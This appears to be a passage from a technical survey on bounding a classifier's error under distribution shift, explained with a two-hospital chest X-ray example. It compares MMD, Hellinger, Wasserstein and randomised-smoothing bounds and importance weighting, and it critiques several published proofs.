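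The norm grows much faster if the step gets steeper while the bandwidth stays fixed. Any g is a combination of waves of different frequencies, and a steeper step needs higher frequencies. The Gaussian kernel multiplies the contribution of a wave of frequency ω to the norm by exp(σ²ω²/4). With σ = 1, this factor is 2.7 at ω = 2, 55 at ω = 4 and about 8,100 at ω = 6. Halving the width of the step roughly doubles the frequencies it needs, which quadruples the exponent. Schölpple and Steinwart mention the same difficulty in learning theory, where a Gaussian kernel of fixed width is slow to approximate functions that are not infinitely smooth.

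A finite norm is harder to guarantee in higher dimensions. In one dimension, limiting the slope of g is enough for a suitable kernel. But Schölpple and Steinwart prove that in three or more dimensions, no RKHS with a bounded kernel contains every bounded function of limited slope on the unit cube. The smoothness that guarantees a finite norm grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 of them. A particular g may still have a small norm, but this has to be shown for that g.

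A hospital that wants only a lower bound on accuracy can save one of the two error terms. If c + g is never below r, then

err_T(h) ≤ E_S[c + g] + B × MMD(S, T).

The average of c + g under S equals the source error plus the average gap between c + g and r at hospital A, where labels exist. The formula does not depend on the gap at hospital B.

### Shifts that the MMD hardly registers

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues give a simple test: a bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on x − x′ is characteristic exactly when it contains waves of every frequency. This property concerns only an MMD of exactly zero, so it does not justify treating a small MMD as evidence that two distributions are nearly the same.

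Let S be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let T have the density 1 + cos(2πnx) on the same interval, for a positive integer n. The total variation distance is half the average of |cos|, which is 1/π ≈ 0.318 for every n. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.1, the MMD is about 0.30 for n = 1, 0.036 for n = 5 and 0.004 for n = 10. A classifier that is wrong exactly where the cosine is positive has an error of 0.5 under S and 0.818 under T, however small the MMD becomes.

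Choosing the best bandwidth for each n raises the MMD, but only to about 0.11 for ten ripples and 0.035 for a hundred. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions on the kernel, clearly different distributions can have an MMD below any given positive number. One can construct such distributions by making them differ at a high frequency.

The MMD's insensitivity to fine ripples is harmless for some classifiers. If a classifier is wrong whenever x exceeds a single threshold, its error changes by at most 1/(2πn) under the rippled density, or 0.016 for ten ripples, because the ripples almost cancel. Large changes in accuracy occur only when a classifier's mistakes alternate with correct answers on the same fine scale as the shift. Any good approximation g then has a very large norm, so the product B × MMD correctly indicates that accuracy could change substantially,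 even though the MMD alone does not.

If k(x, x) is at most 1, functions of norm 1 take values between −1 and 1, so the MMD is at most twice the total variation distance. A large MMD therefore means that the distributions differ substantially.

### How published bounds treat the norm

One approach is to choose a loss for which the norm is easier to control. Ghifary, Balduzzi and colleagues (2015), in *Scatter Component Analysis*, use the squared loss (y − y′)². If the labels are −1 and 1 and the classifier takes the sign of a score, every mistake has a squared loss of at least 1, so the average squared loss is an upper bound on the error. They state that, for any two scoring functions with norm at most 1 and values between −r₀ and r₀, the average squared difference between the functions changes between the distributions by at most 8r₀ times the square root of the "domain scatter". For two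 distributions this square root is half the MMD, so the limit is 4r₀ × MMD.

Their proof has a gap. It requires the product of two functions in the RKHS to be in the same RKHS, with a norm no larger than one function's maximum times the other's norm. To justify this, they treat the RKHS of a universal kernel as the set of all continuous functions. But such an RKHS only has to approximate every continuous function, and Schölpple and Steinwart cite a proof that on sets such as [0, 1]^d no RKHS contains them all. The Gaussian kernel that Ghifary and colleagues use in their experiments gives a counterexample, because exp(−x²/(2σ²)) has norm 1 and maximum 1 but its square is outside the RKHS.

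Changing the kernel repairs the argument. A lemma published by Redko in 2015, and reported in the survey by Redko and colleagues, places the loss |h − f|^q in the space of the kernel k^q, where f is the true labelling function. The squared loss (q = 2) has a norm of at most ‖h − f‖² in the space of k². The square of a Gaussian kernel is a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth smaller by a factor of √2, so one computes the MMD with that kernel. If h and f each have a norm of at most 1, their difference has a norm of at most 2, and the factor in front of the MMD is at most 4. The lemma instead assumes that the loss has a norm of at most 1 and omits the factor. It also requires f to belong to the RKHS, which rules out labels that switch abruptly from −1 to 1. For q = 1, the absolute value introduces kinks, and with a Gaussian kernel the loss is again generally outside the space.

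Ghifary and colleagues describe their bound as loose and pessimistic because it holds for all the functions they consider and all data distributions. They use it to explain why reducing the MMD can help, and it is more useful for that than it would be for hospital B.

Breitholtz and Johansson work with the 0-1 loss. Their MMD bound assumes that some function in the RKHS "uniformly" bounds the expected loss at each input, and it adds the MMD to the source error without a norm factor. Taken literally, that assumption is too weak. The example with two normal curves and bandwidth 5 shows this if the inputs are restricted to the range from −5 to 5, which hardly changes the numbers. The function 2 exp(−x²/50) belongs to the RKHS and is above 1 on the whole range, so it bounds the expected loss at each input. Yet the error changes by 0.197, which is more than the MMD of 0.094. Their proof needs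 the expected loss itself, apart from a constant, to have a norm of at most 1. They add that when no suitable family of functions is known, the bound needs another term for the excess error, which nobody can observe.

The bound covers a classifier drawn at random from a distribution over networks, and this randomness can provide some of the smoothing. Suppose the threshold in the example is drawn from a normal distribution centered at 0.25 instead of being fixed there. The probability of a mistake at x then rises gradually from 0 to 1, exactly as in the blurred step. This removes the jump without any approximation, but the guarantee applies to the average over random thresholds, not to any single threshold.

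Two papers from 2026 state the norm explicitly. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, study conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Under covariate shift that probability can drop. They reweight the labelled source examples to bring their mean embedding as close as possible to the target's, and cap the weights so that a few examples cannot dominate. Their theorem limits the remaining error in the coverage probability to

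B × MMD + 2ε + (5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √ESS.

Here ε is the worst-case approximation error, and ESS is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. With an effective sample size of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.20. The method can perform much better than its guarantee. Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that, in predicting properties of molecules, it reduced the gap between target and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing approaches.

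Jumps are a problem again because ε is a worst-case error. The function they approximate is the probability, given the input, that the true label's score is below a threshold. With a fixed scoring rule, wherever a possible label's score crosses the threshold, this function jumps by that label's probability. If the kernel is continuous, so is the approximation, and 2ε is at least as large as the largest jump. Their result that coverage becomes exact with enough data assumes that ε tends to zero, which such jumps prevent.

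### Bounds for every distribution within a given MMD

Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, prove bounds that hold for all target distributions in a ball around the source. The ball contains every distribution of inputs whose MMD from the source is at most some radius ρ. The labelling may change too, by a total variation distance of at most η on average. For every target in this set, the error differs from the source error by at most

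Bρ + 2a + η,

where a is the largest remainder after subtracting a constant and a function of norm B. With B = 0.9, ρ = 0.05, a = 0.01 and no change in labelling, the limit is 0.065, and a classifier with 95% accuracy at A keeps at least 88.5%. The developers could promise this before hospital B has collected a single film, provided that its films will fall inside the ball.

They also warn that a universal kernel, a small norm for a model fitted to the data, or a small remainder on the sample does not by itself prove that the required B and a hold for the whole population. B concerns the classifier's errors on all films, including those nobody has seen.

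Ariq and colleagues mainly study whether to accept an update that a deployed classifier makes to itself using unlabelled inputs, since the update may do harm. They bound the updated classifier's target error minus the original's, and accept the update only if the upper bound is negative. Bounding the difference helps because inputs on which the two classifiers agree contribute nothing to it.

The embeddings can be used in two ways. The radial bound adds B times the MMD to the source difference. The directional bound keeps the sign by averaging g over the target inputs and subtracting its average over the source inputs. In a constructed test with two possible inputs, the update raises the error by 0.576 at the source and lowers it by 0.576 at the target. The directional bound accepted the update in all 1,000 repetitions. The radial bound could never accept it, because it adds a nonnegative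 amount to the source difference of +0.576.

The directional bound requires a formula for g. If hospital B has this formula, it can average g over its own films, and the distance between the embeddings then matters only for limiting sampling error. The MMD is most useful when one can bound the norm of g without knowing g, or when the target films do not exist yet.

The method was too conservative on more realistic data. On a forest-cover dataset, it rejected every update. Some of these would have raised the error by up to 2.75 percentage points, but a direct check with 10,000 labelled target examples found some small improvements that the bound had missed. For artificially corrupted photographs, the method grouped a neural network's internal features into 32 states and treated the loss as constant within each state. The loss varied within states, the bound's term for this variation averaged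 45.9 percentage points, and the paper reports the bound as vacuous.

### Putting the conditions on the distributions

All of these bounds restrict the loss but not the distributions. Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020), in *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, restrict the distributions instead. They compare finitely many moments, which are averages of polynomials such as x, x² and x³, much as a polynomial kernel would. Because they allow any classifier, they have to restrict the distributions enough that close moments imply a small total variation distance.

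Without such a restriction, two distributions can have similar moments and still be far apart in total variation distance. For example, two bell curves on the interval from 0 to 1, centred at 0.50 and 0.51 and each with a standard deviation of 0.001, have means and mean squares that differ by about 0.01. But the curves barely overlap, so the total variation distance between them is almost 1. Zellinger and colleagues use the same kind of example, with the variance as small as necessary.

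They require three things of both densities, where m is the highest power in the moments:

- The entropy, a measure of how spread out the density is, must be within ε of the largest value possible for any density with the same moments.
- The logarithm of the density must stay between −(3m − 6)/2 and (3m − 6)/2. For m = 5, the density must lie between about 0.011 and 90 everywhere.
- The m-th derivative of the logarithm of each coordinate's density must not be too large.

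The rippled density 1 + cos(2πnx) violates the second condition because it falls to zero in each ripple. The narrow bell curves violate it too.

Let Δ be the sum of the absolute differences between the moments, computed with suitably scaled polynomials, and let C = 2e^((3m−1)/2). If Δ is at most 1/(2C(m + 1)), then under covariate shift

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + √(2C) × Δ + √(8ε).

The constants are severe. For m = 5, the moments must agree to within 0.000038 in total before the theorem applies, and the factor √(2C) is 66. For m = 10 the factor is about 2,800. Allowing more moments admits a richer set of densities, but the factor grows exponentially. The entropy condition is also costly, because an ε of only 0.01 adds 0.28 to the bound. (Half of that would be enough, since the bound uses the doubled total variation distance.)

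Zellinger and colleagues work through a case with moments up to the fifth. Their guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.8, and it requires at least 6.3 billion examples from each distribution and sample moments that differ by at most 0.000023 in total.

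## What do the Hellinger and Wasserstein distances offer instead?

The MMD bound needs a norm that is hard to find when the loss is discontinuous. A bound based on the Hellinger distance holds for any loss between 0 and 1, and it tightens as the source error falls. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the Hellinger distance between two collections of images. The Wasserstein distance measures how far inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it remains informative when the two have no inputs in common. The Wasserstein bound fails for the 0-1 loss, although adding noise to the classifier's inputs can fix this.

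### Distributions as unit vectors

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of two densities:

H(S, T) = √(½ ∫ (√s − √t)²).

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses it to bound a classifier's performance without looking inside the classifier. The paper adapts a technique used in quantum chemistry to bound the average value of a measured quantity.

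The function √s has length 1, because its square integrates to 1, and so does √t. Multiplying out the square in the definition shows that their inner product, ∫ √(s t), equals 1 − H². Call this number c. Accuracy is also an inner product. If f is 1 on the labelled films that h gets right and 0 on the others, then acc_S(h) is the inner product of √s and f√s. Call it a. The bound follows in four steps:

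1. Take the three vectors √t, √s and f√s. We know every inner product among them except z, the inner product of √t and f√s.
2. Arrange these inner products in a 3 × 3 table, the Gram matrix. Its determinant is the squared volume of the box that the three vectors span, so it cannot be negative: a − a² − c²a + 2caz − z² ≥ 0.
3. Solving this quadratic inequality gives z ≥ ca − √(a(1 − a)(1 − c²)).
4. By Cauchy-Schwarz, z² is at most a × acc_T(h). If the limit in step 3 is positive, its square divided by a is therefore a lower bound on target accuracy.

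Suppose h has an accuracy of 0.95 at hospital A and the Hellinger distance to hospital B is 0.1. Then c = 0.99 and z is at least 0.910, so accuracy at B is at least 0.871 and the error is at most 0.129. Written with the source error e = err_S(h), the formula of Weber and colleagues is

err_T(h) ≤ e + 2H(1 − H²)√(2 − H²) × √(e(1 − e)) + H²(2 − H²)(1 − 2e).

In the example, the three terms are 0.050, 0.061 and 0.018.

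The formula is easier to remember as a sum of angles. Let θ be the angle with sin²θ = e, and let φ be the angle between √s and √t, so that cos φ = 1 − H². Then

err_T(h) ≤ sin²(θ + φ).

In the example, θ is 12.9° and φ is 8.1°, and the squared sine of their sum, 21.0°, is 0.129. When φ is no larger than θ, the same argument gives a lower limit on the error of sin²(θ − φ), which is 0.007 here.

The formula applies only while θ + φ is at most 90°, which means H² ≤ 1 − √e. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization for a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, criticise this threshold because it restricts the bound to small shifts. The restriction doesn't matter for classification error, because the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, at the threshold. The bound stops being useful at much smaller shifts. With a source error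 of 0.05, it passes 0.5 at a Hellinger distance of about 0.39.

### Why a low source error tightens the bound

If the Hellinger distance H is 0.1, the total variation distance can be anywhere from H² = 0.01 to H√(2 − H²) = 0.141. A bound that uses total variation distance instead has to assume the larger figure, which raises the limit on the error from 0.129 to 0.191.

The difference arises because the Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities, and making a rare event more common changes the square root of its probability a lot. Raising a classifier's error rate from 0 to 0.05 requires a Hellinger distance of at least 0.159. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 requires only 0.068, and from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.035. The total variation distance needed is 0.05 in all three cases. At H = 0.1, a classifier with no source errors can have a target error of at most 0.02, whereas one with a source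 error of 0.50 can reach 0.64, about as much as total variation distance would allow.

No tighter bound than the formula is possible from e and H alone. In the example, the worst target distribution makes every film that h misclassifies about 2.6 times as common and every other film 8% rarer, and h's error on it is exactly 0.129.

This does not make the Hellinger bound better than the total variation bound for every shift. The three versions of hospital B in the earlier chest-tube table are all at a total variation distance of 0.10 from A, so that bound limits the error to 0.15 each time. Their Hellinger distances differ, and so do the limits:

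| | More tubes | No tubes | More bedside films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance | 0.123 | 0.178 | 0.090 |
| Limit on the error from Hellinger distance | 0.151 | 0.212 | 0.119 |
| Actual error | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

The bound is loosest for the harmless shift that removes all chest tubes, because eliminating a rare kind of film also produces a large Hellinger distance. Someone who knew both distances could use the smaller bound.

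For losses that take more than two values, Weber and colleagues' bound requires both the average and the variance of the loss, and it is tighter when the variance is lower. For the 0-1 loss, an error of e gives a variance of e(1 − e), so the error alone is enough.

The same formula can be derived more briefly with a step from a proof in another setting. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) studies decision problems in which the learner's actions affect the data it sees. Following that proof, we replace each labelled film with a coin that shows only whether h was right. This discards information, which cannot increase an f-divergence, a type of distance that averages a convex function of the density ratio. The divergence between two coins with biases err_T and err_S is therefore at most the divergence between the two hospitals. The smallest and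 largest values of err_T that satisfy this condition are its lower and upper limits. The argument also covers a loss between 0 and 1 if each film's coin has a bias equal to the loss on that film.

The squared Hellinger distance is an f-divergence, and using it to compare the coins gives the bound sin²(θ + φ) again. Other f-divergences can be used in the same way, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average under T of log(t/s). If this divergence is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by 0.10, so a classifier with an error of 0.05 on the training distribution has an error of at most 0.15 on the test distribution. Comparing the coins directly with the Kullback-Leibler divergence lowers that bound to 0.099.

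Some Hellinger bounds use the source error differently. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) restates a 2021 theorem that adds a fixed multiple of the Hellinger distance to the source loss, whatever that loss is. The distance is between distributions of learned features, the numbers that a network computes from each input, and these may be much closer together than the distributions of inputs. But the features must then keep all the information that matters for the label. If a network mapped every film to the same features, the distance between any two hospitals would be zero, even though the error could still differ between them.

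### Experiments with a known distance

Weber and colleagues computed the bound for large networks: EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), BERT on Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa on SNLI (sentence pairs). They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of its kind at that scale. The calculation needs only the losses on a source sample, so the network's size doesn't matter. Their bounds account for sampling error and hold with 99% probability over the draw of the source sample.

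These curves show the largest possible error at each Hellinger distance. They do not show how far any real target is from the source, because the researchers set the distance themselves or knew it by construction. Under covariate shift, one could in principle estimate the distance from unlabelled films, but Weber and colleagues call this estimation "largely an open problem". Treating a sample as if it were the distribution fails for the Hellinger distance, as it does for total variation distance.

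Label shift is an exception, because the class frequencies alone determine the distance. In the earlier example, where the share of pneumonia rises from 20% to 40%, the Hellinger distance H is 0.156. This limits the error at hospital B to at most 0.187, while the total variation distance gives a limit of 0.25. The actual error is 0.075.

A test on CIFAR-10 and Yelp shows a similar gap. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies, some of which removed classes or added new ones, and measured the Hellinger distance and the error for each. The errors stayed well within the bounds. They say this is because random shifts rarely hit the worst case and because the bound covers every shift at the same Hellinger distance, including many that a change in class frequencies cannot produce.

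The bound came much closer to the true error on coloured handwritten digits. In the source, digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and a classifier learns to rely on the colour. The researchers then mixed in a share 1 − γ of digits with the colours swapped. No digit in the source has a swapped colour, so the Hellinger distance is exactly √(1 − √γ). With a source error of zero, the bound simplifies to 1 − γ, which is also the error of a classifier that looks only at colour, because it gets every swapped digit wrong. This is the most favourable case for the bound, as all the added probability falls on digits the classifier gets wrong. Total variation distance gives the same bound here.

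The researchers compared the Hellinger bound with two earlier guarantees based on Wasserstein distance, using two-dimensional data with one Gaussian cloud per class. Shifting both clouds by a vector δ gives a Wasserstein distance of |δ| and a Hellinger distance of √(1 − exp(−|δ|²/8)), so they could plot all the guarantees on one axis. They measured a smooth loss instead of accuracy because the Wasserstein guarantees require one. As the shift grew, one of the Wasserstein guarantees soon became vacuous. Both were looser for wider or deeper networks, while the Hellinger bound hardly depended on the network.

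The Hellinger distance works better in two dimensions than in many, however. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and each shifts by 0.1. Then |δ| is 3.2 and the Hellinger distance is 0.85. A source error of 0.05 could rise to 0.997, even though each pixel shifted by only a tenth of its standard deviation.

Termehchi and colleagues compared the bound with one of their own on forecasts of electricity demand. To estimate the Hellinger distance, they had to fit a mixture of Gaussians to the data, so the result depends on how well the mixture fits. If the estimated distance were too small, the bound on the error would be too low.

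### Wasserstein distance as a cost of moving inputs

We can pair the films at hospital A with those at hospital B and average the distance between the films in each pair. The Wasserstein distance W(S, T) is the smallest average that any pairing achieves, where a pairing may split one film's probability among several others. If we describe each film by its brightness alone, and B's scanner makes every film brighter by 0.03, then W is 0.03.

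This cost equals the integral probability metric for functions of limited slope, which Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, use as the link between distance and error:

W(S, T) = sup (E_S[f] − E_T[f]), over all functions f with slope at most 1.

The slope of f between two inputs is the change in f divided by the distance between them, and the largest slope is the Lipschitz constant of f.

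The bound follows directly from the pairing. Assume covariate shift, and let r(x) again be the probability that h is wrong about film x. If r has a Lipschitz constant L, then r differs by at most L|x′ − x| between the two films of a pair. Averaging over the cheapest pairing gives

|err_T(h) − err_S(h)| ≤ L × W(S, T).

If r changes by at most 2 for each unit of brightness, a brightness shift of 0.03 can change the error by at most 0.06.

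For the 0-1 loss, L is usually infinite. Suppose h is right when brightness is below 0.500 and wrong when it is above. If all of A's films have brightness 0.499 and all of B's have 0.501, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.002, but the error rises from 0 to 1. No finite multiple of W bounds the increase in error in every such case.

One way to avoid the problem is to bound a smoother loss that is never below the 0-1 loss. Let the labels be −1 and 1, and let h predict the sign of a score u. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yu), is at least 1 whenever h is wrong, and it changes with u at a rate of at most 1. For a score u = wx + b, the loss then changes with x at a rate of at most |w|. Suppose w = 4, the distance is 0.02, and the average hinge loss at A is 0.10. If each film keeps its label when it moves, the average hinge loss at B is at most 0.10 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.18, and so is the error.

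### Adding noise to the input

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, keep the 0-1 loss and change the classifier. They add random noise to each input before classifying it, a method called randomised smoothing. An input near the decision boundary is then classified sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and the probability of an error changes gradually as the input moves.

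Their proof applies the total variation bound to the noise. Two nearby inputs x and x′ give two overlapping clouds of noisy inputs. If both have the same label, the probability that h is wrong can differ between them by at most the total variation distance between the clouds. Let ψ(d) be a limit on that distance when x and x′ are d apart, and choose ψ to be concave, so that its graph never curves upward. Averaging over the cheapest pairing, and using the fact that the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average, gives

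|change in accuracy| ≤ ψ(W).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(d) = erf(d / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function. Accuracy can change by at most 4.0 percentage points at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1σ, and by at most 38.3 points at a distance of σ. To keep the change below 5 points, σ has to be at least about eight times the distance.

The two normal curves in the earlier example have a Wasserstein distance of 0.5. If all inputs belong to one class, the error rises from 0.401 to 0.599 without noise, but only from 0.430 to 0.570 with noise of standard deviation 1. The rise with noise is 0.140, which is below the bound of 0.197.

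The guarantee covers the noisy classifier, so it is of little use if the noise makes that classifier inaccurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that too little noise gives a weak guarantee, while too much destroys the information that separates the classes. In the example, the noise made the error change less under shift but raised it on the training distribution.

Randomised smoothing originated as a defence against adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a classifier fail. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that randomised smoothing also bounds the average of a bounded function under distribution shift. The source distribution is the noise around the original input, and the target is the noise around the altered one. For a single input, a low error again allows a tighter bound. If the classifier is right 95% of the time under noise,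 moving the input by half the noise's standard deviation leaves it right at least 87% of the time, whereas the total variation bound guarantees only 75%. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a plane perpendicular to the movement.

The Wasserstein distance limits how far the inputs in a distribution move on average, not how far each one moves. The guarantee of Kumar and colleagues still holds if an attacker leaves alone the images that are hard to change and changes the vulnerable ones more. Computing the guarantee takes only one noisy copy of each image, so it is quick. One calculation with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds.

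The same theorem applies to "unlearnable" datasets, whose publishers alter each image slightly so that models trained on the data fail on ordinary images. If the average alteration is small, a noisy classifier must have similar accuracy on altered and ordinary images, so testing it on held-out altered images would reveal a failure on ordinary ones. In the experiments, accuracy on the two kinds of image was similar, but the noise lowered both substantially.

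### Choosing a distance that fits the shift

The Wasserstein distance depends on how we measure the distance between two inputs. A change in lighting can alter every pixel, making the pixel-by-pixel distance large. Kumar and colleagues instead measure the size of the transformation that turns one image into the other. For colour shifts, the transformation multiplies the red, green and blue intensities by 2 raised to a separate number for each colour, then rescales the result. Its size is the length of the vector of these three numbers. Kumar and colleagues add noise to these numbers, and the bound works as before.

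They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 network. For hue shifts, they rotated each image's hue by a random angle from the full circle. The distribution of rotated images is then the same whether or not the hue has shifted, so ψ is zero and the guaranteed accuracy is 87.9% for a hue shift of any size. For colour shifts, they kept one randomly chosen colour channel and rescaled it, which had the same effect and guaranteed 87.1% accuracy. With Gaussian noise in the colour numbers, or uniform noise in brightness and saturation, the guaranteed accuracy fell as the distance grew.

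The figures stay constant because these classifiers discard the information that the shift changes, much as cropping an X-ray discards a marker in its corner. The method therefore works best when the developers know in advance what will change. The distance between two images is infinite if no colour shift turns one into the other, so the guarantee does not cover a target that differs from the source in some other way. Kumar and colleagues say that their predefined distances may not capture changes in weather or facial expression.

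The guarantee also requires each input to keep its label when it moves. Kumar and colleagues enforce this by making the distance between examples with different labels infinite. A new scanner meets this requirement because it changes the film but not the patient's diagnosis, even if the blur changes the probability of pneumonia given the film. But a change in prevalence makes the distance between the distributions infinite. If 20% of patients at A and 40% at B have pneumonia, every pairing must match some healthy patients with sick ones.

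Hospital B cannot verify this condition with unlabelled films. The closest overall pairing of the films, made without labels, may match a healthy chest with a diseased one that looks similar. The distance between the two sets of films is therefore never larger than the distance used in the theorem, and it can be much smaller.

### Sensitivity limits from network verification

Without noise, a Wasserstein bound needs a limit on how steeply the network's output can change. The tightest such limit is the network's Lipschitz constant, which is computationally intractable to find exactly for ReLU networks in general. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of all the layers gives a crude limit. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of 2, that limit is 1,024, and a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 makes the bound vacuous.

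Gokavarapu and colleagues propose to limit the network's slope using methods from neural network verification, which prove that a network's outputs stay within a given range for all inputs in a region. Exact verification can take time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Faster methods replace each unit with a simpler region that contains all its possible behaviour and track the resulting range from layer to layer. These methods give a valid limit on the slope, but it may be far too high. Gokavarapu and colleagues multiply this limit by the slope of the loss and by the Wasserstein distance.

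The theorem assumes covariate shift, but it wrongly treats the average loss at film x as if only the network's output changed with x. The probability of each label changes too. For example, a program that calls every film healthy always gives the same output, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and the theorem implies that its error cannot change. Yet if pneumonia is twice as common in B as in A, the program's error doubles.

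The theorem does hold if the labels move with the inputs, as in Kumar and colleagues' setting. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume this explicitly in their one-dimensional example. The theorem can also be repaired under covariate shift by limiting how fast the label probabilities change with the input. For two classes and a loss between 0 and 1, if the probability of pneumonia has a slope of at most K, we add K to the slope in the bound. But K is a property of the patients and films, so we can't learn anything about it by verifying the network.

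Restricting the network can lower the sensitivity. Gokavarapu and colleagues consider additive models, which sum separate functions of each input variable. The model's slope limit is the sum of the functions' slope limits, and one can check each function on its own. They give small worked examples but no results on real data.

Termehchi and colleagues take a related approach for recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. They model the shift as a disturbance added to each input sequence. Pairing each sequence with its disturbed version shows that the Wasserstein distance is at most the average size of the disturbance. Their bound multiplies a limit on that size by constants that measure how sensitive the network and the loss are. They get the network's constant by approximating its internal behaviour with a linear system, so the bound is only as reliable as that approximation.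 The bound also applies to numerical forecasts, not classification error.

A different line of work searches for harmful shifts directly. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) describes a test bench that changes the data distribution while keeping the Wasserstein distance within a limit, for example by raising debt-to-income ratios in a credit model's data or ageing the population in a medical model's data. If accuracy drops, the worst case is at least that bad. The search can miss harmful shifts, so it complements an upper bound on error but cannot replace it.

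### What each distance requires

The distances differ most clearly when the two distributions have disjoint supports, meaning no inputs in common. In the earlier corner-marker example, the total variation and Hellinger distances are both 1 however faint the marker is, while the Wasserstein distance and the MMD remain small if the films are otherwise alike. The Hellinger bound can be uninformative even when the supports are only nearly disjoint. For example, the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays are at a Hellinger distance of at least 0.98, which makes the bound vacuous for any classifier with a source error of 0.05.

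| Distance | What the bound asks of the loss | Can one estimate the distance from samples? | Disjoint supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Values between 0 and 1 | Not in general; a source-versus-target classifier gives only a lower limit | Distance 1, bound vacuous |
| Hellinger | Values between 0 and 1 | No reliable general method; easy if only known class frequencies change | Distance 1, bound vacuous |
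| Wasserstein | A known limit on its slope, which rules out jumps | Yes for inputs, but slowly in high dimensions | Distance reflects how far apart the inputs are |
| Wasserstein with noisy inputs | Values between 0 and 1, and labels that move with the inputs | Only with labels at both sites, or if one knows how the inputs moved | Same, but infinite if class frequencies differ |
| MMD | A known norm, apart from a constant and a small remainder | Yes, at a rate that does not depend on dimension | Can be small if the inputs are similar |

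## What must be assumed about the labels?

Hospital B has an archive of films but no diagnoses. There could be two versions of B, ordinary and reversed, with identical films. Every film that comes from a patient with pneumonia in the ordinary version comes from a healthy patient in the reversed one, and vice versa. The classifier h takes only the films as input, so it gives the same answers in both versions, and every answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. If h has accuracy a in the ordinary version, it has accuracy 1 − a in the reversed one.

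Any calculation from A's labelled films and B's unlabelled films gives the same result in both cases. With a = 0.95, a valid lower bound on accuracy therefore cannot exceed 0.05, and a valid upper bound cannot be less than 0.95. The single estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 0.50, is off by 45 percentage points in either case. Other labellings of the same films would give h any accuracy from 0 to 1. The distance between the two film distributions, which may even be zero, is the same for all these labellings, so it cannot bound h's accuracy without an assumption about the labels.

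A complete reversal is far-fetched for pneumonia, but a classifier can end up reversed even when the labels have not changed. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network could learn the intended rule, or it could learn a rule that gives the intended answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer otherwise. Both rules fit every training image, so the training data cannot show which one the network has learned.

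### Reweighting hospital A's films

Covariate shift excludes the reversed hospital, at least for films of kinds that A also has. If the probability of pneumonia given the film is the same at A and B, then A's labelled films show how often h is wrong on each kind of film, and B's unlabelled films show how common each kind is there. Together these give the error at B. Let r(x) again be the probability that h is wrong about film x, let s(x) and t(x) be the densities of films at A and B, and let w(x) = t(x)/s(x). Then

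err_T(h) = ∫ r(x) t(x) dx = ∫ r(x) w(x) s(x) dx = E_S[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)].

The first equality uses covariate shift, because it applies A's error rates r to B's films. The second uses overlap, because w(x) is undefined for a film that occurs at B but never at A. Importance weighting estimates the last expression from A's labelled films, weighting each film by w. Covariate shift and overlap are together enough to determine the target error, though Breitholtz and Johansson call them strong assumptions.

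In the earlier example of two hospitals whose patients differ only in age, four in five patients at A are under 65, compared with half at B. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. If the classifier's error is 4% on younger patients and 9% on older ones, the weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.09 = 0.065, which equals the error at B. Where importance weighting works, it is better than a bound based on distance, which gives only a range.

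If overlap fails for some of B's films, the formula still covers the rest. Suppose that 10% of B's films are side views, which A never takes, and that the weighted average over A's films is 0.045. The side views can add between 0 and 0.10, so the error at B is between 0.045 and 0.145.

### Large density ratios

The weighted average is exact for whole distributions, but a sample gives only an estimate of it. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance with n labelled films from A is

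(E_T[w ℓ] − err_T(h)²) / n.

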